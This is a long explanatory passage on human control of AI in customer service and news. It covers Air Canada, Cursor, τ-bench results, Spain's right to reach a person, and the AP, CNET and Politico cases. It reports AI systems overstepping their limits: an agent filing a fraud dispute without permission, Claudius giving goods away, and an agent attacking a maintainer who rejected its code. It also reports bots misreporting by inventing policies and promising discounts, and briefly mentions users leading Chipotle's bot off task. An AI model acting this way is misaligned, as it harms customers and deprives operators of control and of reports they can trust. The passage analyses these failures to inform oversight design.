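(1 − p)W > H, or p < 1 − H/W.

If a clerk's time costs 5 euros per case and a wrong answer costs 50, the software should pass a case to a clerk whenever it is less than 90 percent sure of its answer. The cost of a wrong answer includes refunds, lost customers and sometimes damages, which Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misstated a policy.

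Suppose the shop sets its service manager a target for cases closed without staff, and each such case is worth 10 euros to her in bonus or approval. Escalation then costs her 15 euros, and the threshold falls to 70 percent. A case in which the software's confidence is 80 percent is no longer escalated. The shop saves 5 euros on escalation but loses an expected 10 euros from the risk of a wrong answer, while the manager gets closer to her target. If customers who receive wrong answers leave without complaining, she may not see the cost of 50 euros, and the threshold will drop further.

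The manager can also reach the target by hiding the button that connects customers to a person. The number of cases closed without staff rises when the software solves more problems, but also when more customers give up. Repeat inquiries, which Klarna reported, are a better measure because they include customers whose problem came back, but they leave out those who stopped trying. A firm could find these customers by contacting a random sample a week after their cases were closed and asking whether the problem was solved.

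### Software that suggests replies

An employee has much more control when she writes to the customer herself and software only suggests what to say. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied such a system with data from more than 5,000 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. The system read each chat as it happened and suggested replies and links to technical documents. The agent could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. This is close to approval before action, except that the agent can also write her own reply without first rejecting a suggestion.

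The company introduced the system gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet. On average, access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 percent. The least experienced and least skilled agents gained about 30 percent, and the quality of their work also improved. Agents with two months' experience who used the software did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The best and most experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

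The difference makes sense because the system had learned from past conversations and favoured the habits of successful agents, which experts mostly had already. The small loss of quality suggests that experts sometimes accepted a suggestion when their own reply would have been better, which would be a mild form of automation bias. This could also leave the system with less to learn later, because the best agents' chats contain less new material when they send what it proposes.

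Agents followed a little over a third of the suggestions on average. Wagner's last sign of quasi-automation is the absence of regular disagreement, and by that measure the agents were clearly doing more than automatically approving suggestions. Those who followed the suggestions more closely from the start gained more, and agents followed them more over time. This doesn't prove that following them more would help everybody, since agents chose how much to follow, and those with the most to learn may have had the best reasons to follow them closely.

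The study also found that when the system was out of service, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before they got it, and the improvement was larger for those who had followed its suggestions closely. They had apparently learned from the software, whereas the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas without AI than before they started using it. An agent who reads a suggestion next to a customer's question and decides whether to send it may practise the skill she needs, while a doctor who waits for a signal may practise less. However, the two studies measured different things. The outages were occasional, and speed in a chat doesn't show whether an agent could tell a wrong suggestion from a right one.

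These results come from a single company that introduced its system in 2020 and 2021, and current models write far better replies. Better suggestions would probably raise the gains, but they would also give agents fewer reasons to disagree. The arrangement also saves much less labour than Klarna's. If each agent solves 15 percent more problems per hour, the work of 100 agents still takes 87, so a company can't halve its staff with suggestions alone.

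### Surveys of job cuts and reversals

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank attracted attention partly because they took back some of the work they had given to AI, so their cases are weak evidence of how often this happens. In an October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders by the research firm Gartner, 20 percent said they had cut staff because of AI. If these leaders were a random sample, the true share would probably lie between 16 and 24 percent. The figure doesn't show whether customers got worse service or whether the companies later regretted the cuts.

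Leaders also have to decide which job cuts count as caused by AI. Hyatt dismissed 30 percent of its in-house customer support staff for the Americas in 2025. A spokesperson said this had nothing to do with its use of AI, although the hotel chain uses AI to reduce its customer service spending. Salespeople at several technology companies told Bloomberg that they routinely present call centre AI as a way to lower labour costs. A company might therefore deny that AI caused a cut to avoid criticism, or blame AI for a cut it would have made anyway. Commonwealth Bank's union accused the bank of blaming AI in this way when it spoke of job cuts dressed up "as innovation".

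Robert Half, a recruitment firm, has surveyed employers about rehiring after cutting jobs because of AI. Respondents can report that they refilled a position, but they may not know whether the software failed, demand grew or the new job merely has the old title. A company that refilled 5 of the 100 jobs it cut and one that refilled all 100 have both rehired. Robert Half earns money when companies recruit, so it has a reason to publicise such results.

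Sinch, which sells communication software to businesses, asked companies about AI agents they had withdrawn after putting them into service. A withdrawal is a clearer sign of trouble than a new job advertisement, but it can be permanent or last only an afternoon. It can also show that human control is working, if an employee noticed a fault and had the authority to switch the agent off. A company that has never withdrawn an agent may have a very good one, or it may not be checking what the agent tells customers.

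## Air Canada and Cursor: chatbots that misstate company policy

When a chatbot answers a question about a company's rules, the customer may act on the answer before any employee has seen it. This happened to a passenger of Air Canada in 2022 and to users of the programming tool Cursor in 2025. Both companies had let software explain their policies, though not set them, and customers had no easy way to tell a real rule from a false one.

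### A bereavement fare from Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website the same day. The airline offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the immediate family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in the dispute that followed, quotes the chatbot's answer from a screenshot. According to that answer, customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. But the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the website, where the policy was that the airline did not accept requests after the trip.

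Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way. There is no evidence that they discussed claiming the reduction afterwards. The employee probably didn't know what the chatbot had written, and Moffatt had no reason to ask about a rule that seemed clear.

Moffatt paid full price for both flights and applied for the refund on 17 November. Months of emails followed. On 8 February 2023, 89 days after the chatbot's answer, an Air Canada employee admitted that the answer had contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay the difference, and Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

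### Who answers for a chatbot's mistakes

The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes someone a loss. Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- Relying on it caused a loss.

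Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that Moffatt had proved all five. Air Canada objected that the correct rule was available on a page of its website that the chatbot had linked to. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of the site more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other.

Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. Some accounts, such as the law journal article *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, attribute the separate-entity claim to the airline, though the words are Rivers's.

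He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to 812.02 with interest and fees. His calculation contains two 10-dollar errors, one in the total Moffatt paid and one in what the first flight should have cost. The damages should have been 670.88 dollars.

Moffatt could enforce the order through the provincial court, but the decision does not bind courts in other cases. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. The lawyer Sookman (2024) considers it an incremental development of existing law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, since it gave no information about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. A company that could show that it had tested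 its chatbot carefully might do better, because the claim depends on negligence.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store* favours a stricter approach based on the law of agency, which can bind a company to promises that its representative appears to have authority to make. The company chooses the chatbot and can monitor it, whereas the customer can't tell which promises the company has authorised. Under this approach, the customer would not have to prove that the company was careless.

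Even a strict rule gives a company little reason to look for errors if few customers file claims. Suppose a chatbot misstates a policy in one of 1,000 conversations, each error costs the customer 650 dollars, and one in 50 of these customers goes to a tribunal and wins 812 dollars. On average, customers lose 65 cents per conversation, but the company pays 1.6 cents.

### Cursor's invented login rule

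In April 2025 Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, began to log users out when they switched between devices. Some users contacted customer support and, according to Fortune, received an email from "Sam", an AI bot, describing the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy that did not exist.

Cursor cofounder Michael Truell corrected the answer on Reddit. "We have no such policy," he wrote, blaming "a front-line AI support bot", according to eWeek. He later explained that a security update had caused the logouts. Cursor now labels AI-written support replies. It is unclear how many customers the company lost. Fortune and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* mention reports of cancellations, while eWeek mentions threats to cancel.

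The invented rule was believable because it explained the logouts users were seeing. Users who accepted the explanation had no reason to report the logouts again, so the bot's answer could stop the complaints that would have alerted Cursor's engineers to the fault. The error came out because users compared their experiences on public forums. Moffatt, acting alone with a screenshot, needed 15 months to get a decision.

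A label warns customers that a reply may be wrong, but they can't check it against the company's internal policy. One advantage of software that only suggests replies is that an employee can do this before each reply goes out. Cursor continued to automate support, this time for its own employees. By December 2025, its AI help desk handled 80 percent of their support tickets, according to Nolan (2025) in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*.

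Newer systems still make such errors. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* reports that an AI tool at Who Gives A Crap, an Australian toilet paper subscription company, wrongly insisted to a customer that the price was about to double.

### False promises and unauthorised acts

A company can use ordinary software to prevent a chatbot from paying an unauthorised refund, and will find the payment in its accounts if it goes through. But if the chatbot falsely tells a customer that she will get a refund, the company can find the error only by reading the conversation.

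An online shop's chatbot promised a customer a discount that would have cost the shop thousands of pounds, according to the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC. The owner said that the chatbot had no authority over money and that staff had to approve every discount by hand. The customer threatened to go to a small claims court, and the shop refunded the whole order. This is a single, thinly sourced account, but it describes a real gap, because requiring staff to approve discounts did not stop the chatbot from promising them.

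In a 2025 experiment, the AI company Anthropic let its chatbot Claudius run a small shop for a month. Claudius gave goods away without permission and lost more than 200 dollars, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos* (2025). It also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

### Limits on what a service agent may say and do

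A company can reduce false statements by tying a bot's answers to approved text. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a support agent built this way, with ten documents of product rules, a set of questions and answers, and a reference guide. A separate map records what each document covers and which one takes precedence. A map like this could have settled the conflict between Air Canada's chatbot and its bereavement page.

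The bot can still misstate the approved text when it paraphrases it. Okoone's *Generative AI customer service creates a control problem* therefore recommends prewritten answers where the facts must be exact. But somebody has to keep those answers correct. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that it is unclear whether Air Canada's chatbot used AI. If it didn't, an employee may have written the false answer in advance, and restricting the bot to approved text would not have corrected it.

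Acts are easier to restrict because the bot has to go through other software to perform them. Suppose the online shop lets its bot request refunds. Before any money moves, the payment system can check that:

1. the order exists and nobody has refunded it already;
2. the customer bought the product less than two years ago;
3. the refund is no more than 30 euros;
4. the day's automatic refunds are still below a fixed total.

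If a request fails the first or second check, the system rejects it. If it fails the third or fourth, a clerk decides. The daily total is necessary because 400 wrongful refunds of 30 euros would cost the shop 12,000 euros in a day, even though each refund was within the single-refund limit. Fortune (2026) describes similar protections for AI agents that shop on a customer's behalf, including limits for each task, a check before each action and records that reveal later changes.

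These checks are stronger than instructions alone because they work even if a customer gets the bot to ignore its instructions. CX Foundation (2026) reports that in March 2026 Chipotle's service agent answered coding questions after users led it away from customer service.

The shop can treat promises like payments. If a reply mentions a price, a deadline or a right to a refund, the software can insert approved wording or hold the reply until a clerk has read it. This would slow only answers that customers are likely to rely on when they spend money.

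### How reliably agents follow rules

Researchers measure how well AI agents follow rules, such as refund policies and change fees (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026), with a family of tests called τ-bench ("tau-bench"). In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had a language model play the customer while an AI agent served it under a company's rules. They then checked whether the company's database was correct after the conversation. Even GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed fewer than half the tasks.

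A single attempt is weak evidence of how reliably a service will handle a request it gets hundreds of times. The tests therefore also measure pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task in all of k separate attempts. GPT-4o's pass^8 was below 25 percent on the retail tasks.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by spreading an invented bank's rules across 698 documents. The average task requires information from about 19 of them. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it. Sierra, which developed the tests and sells customer service agents, published newer results in its *τ-knowledge* (2026). The highest scores since then come from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses the banking tasks but may set them up differently.

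| Model | Tested by | One attempt | All four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Sierra | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Sierra | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | Artificial Analysis | 50.7% | not reported |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Artificial Analysis | 51.3% | not reported |

If every task were equally hard for GPT-5.5, it would succeed on all four attempts at a task only about 2 percent of the time (0.374⁴). The actual figure is ten times higher, so it must handle some tasks almost every time and others almost never. A company could delegate only the requests that its agent handles reliably, but it would need repeated trials to find them. When GPT-5.5 completed a task once, its chance of also succeeding on the next three attempts was about 55 percent (20.6/37.4).

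Even when Shi and colleagues gave the agents the necessary documents, the best model completed only 39.7 percent of the tasks. Some agents also did more than the customer had asked. In an example from Sierra, an agent correctly ordered a replacement card and then filed a fraud dispute without permission. Agents do far better when the rules are simpler to apply. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a score of 99.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on an older set of telephone support tasks.

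High scores on older tests call for some caution. The Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's worked examples included test questions. The score on the banking tasks depends on the final state of the database, a limitation that matters more for Air Canada and Cursor. An agent could misinform a customer by inventing a login policy and still pass, because the invention changes nothing in the database.

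### Spain's right to reach a person

Spain's Law 10/2025, published in the official gazette BOE (2025), gives customers the right to speak to a person instead of a chatbot. It came into force on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). The law applies alongside data-protection rules on automated decisions.

The law forbids companies from offering only automated service. A customer dealing with a bot must be able to ask for a person at any point, and the company must connect 95 percent of these requests within three minutes on average. A customer dissatisfied with the employee can ask for a supervisor. The company may not cut her off because she has waited too long. When it refuses a claim, it must give precise reasons and address each point she raised, normally within 15 working days.

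Suppliers of water, energy, passenger transport, post, telecommunications and financial services must comply with the new law regardless of size. Other companies must comply if they have at least 250 employees, a turnover above 50 million euros or a balance sheet above 43 million. The law also covers foreign companies that serve consumers in Spain. Rules specific to telecommunications and finance take precedence over it, and its audits and penalties do not apply to financial companies, which have their own supervisors. Non-profit organisations that provide basic services are exempt until the government issues adapted rules.

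The right would probably not have helped Moffatt. The law defines customers as people who have bought something, signed a contract or received a personalised offer, so it may not cover someone asking a question before booking. Moffatt had also spoken to an employee on the first day, but had no reason to doubt the chatbot's answer. The right would have been more useful to Cursor's users, who could see that something was wrong.

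Companies object to the cost. The law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026) expects that insurers will have to reorganise their internal processes. The Balearic employers' confederation CAEB has circulated advice that companies should involve their operations, sales, legal, quality and IT departments, and build a handover from bot to person that works from the start of a conversation. Neither estimates the cost, but part of it results from the three-minute standard.

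Call centres estimate waiting times with a formula known as Erlang C. Let a be the workload, measured as the number of clerks it would keep busy all the time, n the number of clerks on duty, h the average length of a call and C the probability that a caller has to wait at all. The share of callers who reach a clerk within time t is

1 − C·e^(−(n − a)t/h).

Suppose 60 customers an hour ask to speak to a person and each call takes six minutes, which is enough work for six clerks. With seven clerks, 63 percent of callers get through within three minutes. With eight, 87 percent do, and with nine, 96 percent. To reach 96 percent, the company has to pay nine clerks to do the work of six, and each is idle a third of the time. These figures assume that calls arrive at random and nobody hangs up, so they somewhat overstate how many clerks are needed.

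A call centre with ten times as many calls would need only about 65 clerks to handle enough calls to keep 60 constantly busy. Callers would often find every clerk busy, but most waits would be short, because with 65 six-minute calls in progress, one ends every five or six seconds on average. The objection is therefore much stronger for small companies than for large ones. Spain exempts most small companies outside the basic services, but a small bus operator has to meet the same three-minute standard as a national airline, unless it shares a call centre with others.

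## The Associated Press, CNET and Politico: news written by software

The Associated Press, an American news agency, began automating its short reports on company earnings in 2014. Within months it stopped checking most of them before publication, and its editors say that errors have been rare. CNET, a technology site, had editors review every article that an AI tool drafted in late 2022 and early 2023, but it later had to correct more than half of them.

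This suggests that control doesn't depend mainly on a person approving each article. AP's software put numbers into sentences that people had prepared and tested, whereas CNET's wrote new sentences every time. At Politico, which covers American politics, nobody in the newsroom reviewed the AI's text, and journalists needed a union contract and an arbitrator to do anything about it.

### Company earnings at the Associated Press

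Reporters at the Associated Press (AP) used to write about 300 stories a quarter on the quarterly results of listed US companies. In 2014, AP announced that automation would let it provide up to 4,400 a quarter, each 150 to 300 words long. By 2015 it was producing more than 3,000.

People still do much of the work, but they do it before the software writes anything. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research go through company filings, press releases and share prices to compile the numbers AP has asked for. Wordsmith, a program made by Automated Insights, then assembles each story by following rules that AP's editors helped to set (Roush, 2015, *How automation helps the AP write earnings stories*).

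One of these stories, the Associated Press' *Netflix beats 2Q profit forecasts*, gives Netflix's earnings as 9 cents a share and the analysts' average estimate as 2 cents, then says the results exceeded Wall Street's expectations. A simple rule is enough to produce that statement. The software writes "exceeded" if earnings are above the estimate, and uses other wordings if they match it or fall short. An editor can test the rule with three invented companies, one for each outcome, to learn which wording the software will use for any real company.

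AP also tested the software on real stories. The first appeared in mid-July 2014, and Poynter (2014) reported that people were checking all of them. Editors logged the errors and sent them to Automated Insights, which adjusted the program. In October, AP began sending out stories without anyone reading them first, according to The Verge. Journalists continued to update or follow up on about 120 of the 3,000 stories (4 percent) each quarter.

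From October, AP delegated the writing of individual stories to software but kept control of the rules. An editor who finds a badly worded sentence can change the template once and correct every later story that uses it, but a mistake in the template will appear in hundreds of stories on the same day.

Philana Patterson, the AP editor who oversaw the project, told Talking Biz News that testing had uncovered a fair number of errors. After these were fixed, she said, almost the only remaining cause of errors was someone entering a number incorrectly at the start. She also said AP made far fewer errors than when its reporters wrote the stories, and that automation had freed about 20 percent of the time they had spent on earnings reports.

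AP did not publish error counts with these claims, and a lower error rate could still mean more wrong stories. For example, reporters who made mistakes in 3 percent of 300 stories a quarter would produce 9 wrong stories, while software that made mistakes in 1 percent of 3,000 would produce 30. Many of the additional stories are about smaller companies that AP did not cover before, so fewer people are likely to read them closely and report errors. However, they give those companies' investors AP coverage they previously lacked.

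### When the data are wrong

In July 2015, AP published an automated story that got Netflix's earnings wrong. Netflix had just split its stock seven-for-one, replacing each share with seven. Talking Biz News attributes the error to data that did not account for the split. On the day the story was published, AP said it did not yet know the cause, according to Fusion's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*

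Software can misreport a company's earnings even if every number is accurate. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn 35 cents a share. The company then splits each share into seven, which makes the same forecast 5 cents. It announces earnings of 6 cents, better than expected. If the data feed still contains the old forecast, the software compares 6 with 35 and reports a terrible quarter. A business reporter would probably question why a healthy company had missed its forecast by more than 80 percent, but the template has no step for questioning the result.

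The Los Angeles Times had a similar problem with Quakebot, a program that turns alerts from the United States Geological Survey into short articles. In June 2017, Quakebot reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara. The earthquake had happened in 1925. The survey had sent an alert by mistake while correcting the earthquake's location in its historical records, and the alert gave the year as 2025.

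A rule that rejected earthquakes dated in the future would have stopped this article. AP could also hold any story in which earnings and forecast differ by a factor of five or more until an editor has checked it. But someone has to think of each rule first, and facility managers had the same difficulty when they tried to list every unacceptable state of a cooling system. An advantage of news templates is that after an error, an editor can add the missing rule and be fairly sure that the same error won't return.

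### CNET's 77 reviewed articles

In November 2022, CNET began publishing personal finance explainers drafted with what it called an "internally designed AI engine". Their titles included "What Is Compound Interest?" and "How to Close A Bank Account". By January 2023 it had published 77 of them, about 1 percent of its output in that period, according to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*. The byline was "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to click on it to learn that software was involved.

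Connie Guglielmo, CNET's editor-in-chief, said that editors generated an outline, then expanded and edited the AI's draft before publishing it. She also said that an editor with expertise in the topic had reviewed and fact-checked every story. Under this process, editors approved each story before publication and had full authority to change or reject a draft.

Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) then examined the article on compound interest, one that Guglielmo herself had pointed to, and found three mistakes:

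| What the article claimed | What is true |
|---|---|
| A deposit of $10,000 at 3 percent will earn $10,300 in the first year | It will earn $300, for a balance of $10,300 |
| A $25,000 car loan at 4 percent costs a flat $1,000 in interest a year | Interest falls as the borrower repays the loan |
| A one-year certificate of deposit compounds only once, when it matures | Some banks compound it daily or monthly |

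The mistake about loans is large enough to affect a borrower's decision. On a five-year loan with equal monthly payments, the borrower would pay about $2,600 in total interest, not the $5,000 the article implied. Readers of an article explaining compound interest were unlikely to know this.

CNET corrected the article, audited the others and paused the project. Engadget counted corrections on 41 of the 77 articles, or 53 percent. Guglielmo said that only a small number were substantial and that others involved problems such as incomplete company names or transposed numbers. CNET also replaced phrases that were "not entirely original". The 53 percent would be easier to interpret if CNET had audited 77 articles by its human writers in the same way, since a careful audit would probably have found some errors in those too. But the mistakes about interest were basic, and an expert had supposedly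 checked the article.

### Why the editors missed the errors

CNET never published how long its editors spent on a draft or what they checked. According to Futurism, Guglielmo said the copied phrases were missed either because the editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or because the checker had failed. Futurism itself suggested that the factual errors got through because editors who approve large amounts of AI text stop paying close attention, like the safety drivers of self-driving cars.

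Automation bias may have contributed to the missed errors. But the editors probably didn't face a "flood" of articles, because 77 in under three months is only about one a day. They may have missed the errors without being especially tired or careless.

The arithmetic in the sentence about the savings account is correct. Ten thousand dollars at 3 percent does grow to $10,300 in a year, so an editor who checked the calculation would have found no error. The mistake is in the word "earn", since the saver earns only $300. Because the sentence is also grammatical and confident in tone, someone reading at normal speed could easily miss the mistake.

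A human writer usually gives an editor more help than this. Gizmodo points out that an editor can normally assume a human writer has tried to be accurate, but can't assume this of an AI. She may also know that a particular reporter is good on mortgages and weak on tax. A reporter who is unsure of a fact often avoids stating it or leaves a note, and the editor can ask her where a figure came from. A language model's false sentences read much like its true ones, so the editor can't tell from the style which ones to check.

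She therefore has to check everything. Suppose an article contains 40 factual claims and the software gets each one right 98 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole article is correct is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45.

If a draft contains 40 claims and 2 percent of the software's claims are false, more than half of the drafts contain at least one error. If an editor catches four out of five false claims, the error rate per claim falls to 0.4 percent, but about 15 percent of the published articles still contain an error. To reduce that share to 1 percent, she would have to catch nearly 99 percent of the false claims. At two minutes per claim, a full check takes 80 minutes, and a knowledgeable writer might not need much longer to write a simple explainer from scratch.

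An editor does most of the work of checking a template only once. If an earnings story contains four sentences with three possible wordings each, there are 81 combinations, and she can generate and read them all in an afternoon. Later stories can differ only in their numbers and names. If she reads 81 articles by a language model, she can estimate roughly how often it makes mistakes, but she can't infer whether the 82nd is correct.

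CNET had used both kinds of software. A former employee told The Verge that it had used Wordsmith, the program AP used, for at least a year and a half, and that staff called the program "Mortgotron" because it was used for stories on mortgage rates. Those stories did not cause the scandal. This fits the comparison, but nobody seems to have audited them as thoroughly as the 77 explainers.

The Verge's reporting also suggests why other CNET staff did not provide a second check on the AI articles. Few people outside the small finance team knew which tools it used, and some staff could not tell whether a co-worker or software had written a story, so they did not know when to be suspicious. CNET's owner at the time, Red Ventures, earned a commission when readers signed up for financial products through its sites, so it profited from articles that ranked highly in search results. A factual error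 in an article about certificates of deposit would have little effect on that income unless it became public.

### Invented books and an invented quotation

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books. Ten of the books did not exist, though the list attributed them to real authors. A freelance writer had compiled the list with AI and not checked it. He worked for King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. The Philadelphia Inquirer also carried the supplement.

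Each party had some reason to rely on another to do the checking. King Features could expect a professional writer to have verified his own list. The Sun-Times bought the supplement finished from an established supplier, and its newsroom had neither written nor reviewed it. Readers who saw the newspaper's name on the supplement could reasonably assume that its editors had at least looked at it.

A long chain can provide good protection if every party does its own check. If the writer, the supplier and the newspaper each catch 70 percent of invented titles independently, fewer than 3 percent get past all three. If each relies on the others and catches only 10 percent, 73 percent get through. A newspaper can't tell from its supplier's contract which situation it is in. It would have to check a sample itself, which for a list of books takes a few minutes with a library catalogue.

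In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article because it contained quotations that AI had made up. The article attributed them to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain widely used charting software, and was about an AI agent that had published an attack on him after he rejected its code. The reporter said he had been ill and had used AI tools to help extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog, but had ended up with paraphrases instead of Shambaugh's actual words. Shambaugh noticed because he knew he had never written the quotations.

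No supplier was involved, and the reporter, an experienced writer on AI, had used the software for a small step in his own work. An editor who received the article therefore had no obvious reason to treat it as AI text. This makes it hard to apply a rule that requires special review only for articles "written by AI".

These errors were easier to detect than CNET's. An editor needs to understand loans to see that a flat $1,000 a year is wrong, but anyone can search for a book title or look for a quoted sentence in the original blog post. Ordinary software can do part of this checking by flagging any quotation that does not appear word for word in the source. A newsroom with little time for review might best start with names, titles and quotations, because a language model can invent them convincingly and a person can verify them in seconds.

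### Politico: two products that nobody edited

Unlike CNET's editors, Politico's journalists had no chance to review AI text before the company published it. Their union, the PEN Guild, also represents staff at Politico's sister publication E&E News. It ratified its first contract, which included rules on AI, in 2024.

NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) describes two of these rules. Politico had to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering also had to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

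The dispute concerned two products:

- Live Summaries produced running coverage of the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024. Politico put the summaries near the top of its homepage.
- Report Builder, developed with the company CapitolAI, went live in March 2025. It generated policy reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations to articles by Politico's journalists.

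The union had specific complaints about both. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), one live summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. Report Builder's output described Roe v. Wade as still law, three years after the Supreme Court overturned it, and included false lobbying causes for groups that did not exist. Subscribers who pay for policy information could have relied on such a report at work.

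The union said that Politico had quietly removed errors from the summaries, but later wrote in its account of the ruling that the summaries "were not corrected". Both can be true if Politico deleted the text without publishing a correction, which would have left readers who had already seen the errors unaware of them.

At the hearing in July 2025, a lawyer asked Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, whether he would publish some of Report Builder's faulty output as articles. He said the information "does not reflect reality, so in that sense, no". But he argued that the tool was "outside the newsroom", and so not subject to newsroom standards, because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. Roush (2025) describes this testimony in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, drawing on Nieman Lab's account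 of the transcript.

This argument has some merit, since publishers sell databases, events and advertising that reporters don't edit, and Politico presented the tools as experiments. But Report Builder produced text with a headline, under Politico's brand, that cited Politico's journalism. The union was objecting specifically to the lack of editorial review. If that lack were enough to put a product outside the newsroom, a company could avoid a duty to review AI text by not reviewing it.

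The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. He found that Politico had broken the contract with both products by failing to give notice and bargain, and by leaving out human oversight. If accuracy and accountability are the baseline, he wrote, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". This account of the ruling comes from the side that won, but Politico's management did not publicly dispute it. Its chief executive and global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision, and that the company had to adapt quickly and did not plan on "being left behind". *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reproduces their statement in full.

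The ruling left the remedy to be negotiated. After months of talks in 2026, Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Politico could in principle have kept Report Builder and had editors read each report. But the tool wrote a new report whenever a subscriber asked for one, and their review would have removed much of the speed that made it attractive.

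### What a contract can and cannot secure

Like the Commonwealth Bank staff who saw that the phones were still ringing, Politico's journalists had noticed and understood the errors but had no authority over products that another department ran. Their contract gave them a way to get the decision changed, but it was slow. The union filed its first grievance in August 2024, and the ruling came 15 months later. Report Builder was launched, criticised and defended in the meantime. An editor with access to the tool could have taken a false report offline in a minute.

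As the union describes it, the notice clause applies only if a tool affects journalists' duties or jobs, so a product that harms readers but leaves the newsroom's work unchanged might not require notice. The oversight clause covers such a product better because it concerns the quality of the AI's output. But the union's summary doesn't specify what oversight must involve, such as whether someone must read every text or check a sample.

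The publisher Ziff Davis agreed on somewhat clearer wording with its union in July 2024. Any content created by generative AI must have "the editorial review of human beings with editing responsibilities", according to Nieman Lab, which read the contract. The contract does not restrict the tasks for which journalists may use AI, so they could use it to draft a whole article.

This clause would have ruled out both of Politico's products, because nobody with editing responsibilities reviewed their output. It would not have prevented CNET's errors, because CNET's editors had the right job titles and did review the drafts, at least according to Guglielmo. A clause can secure an editor's authority fairly easily, but whether she has enough time to review drafts depends on staffing. A union that wanted to protect that time might ask for a limit on how many AI drafts one editor handles in a day.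 The employer would probably resist, since such a limit also caps the savings.

### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

European law now gives publishers a reason of their own to have a person review AI text. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the text is artificial. The publisher does not have to do so if the text meets two conditions:

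1. It has gone through human review or editorial control.
2. A person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The idea behind the exemption is reasonable. If an editor has checked a text and the newspaper takes responsibility for it, readers can treat it like any other article, and a label might make them wrongly think nobody had checked it. Newspapers also use software for so many small tasks that readers would soon learn very little from labels on everything.

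The Act's labelling requirement would probably apply to some of the cases in this section and not others. Politico's products would have needed a label, because no one reviewed them. If interest rates and bank accounts count as matters of public interest, CNET's explainers might well have been exempt, because editors had reviewed them and CNET took responsibility for them. The exemption could therefore have covered these articles even though more than half of them needed correcting. AP published its earnings stories without review, but the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably excludes simple templates.

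Article 50(4) does not specify how thorough the human review has to be. If a two-minute skim counts, it removes the need for a label just as an 80-minute check does, and a publisher has no reason under the article to pay for the longer review.

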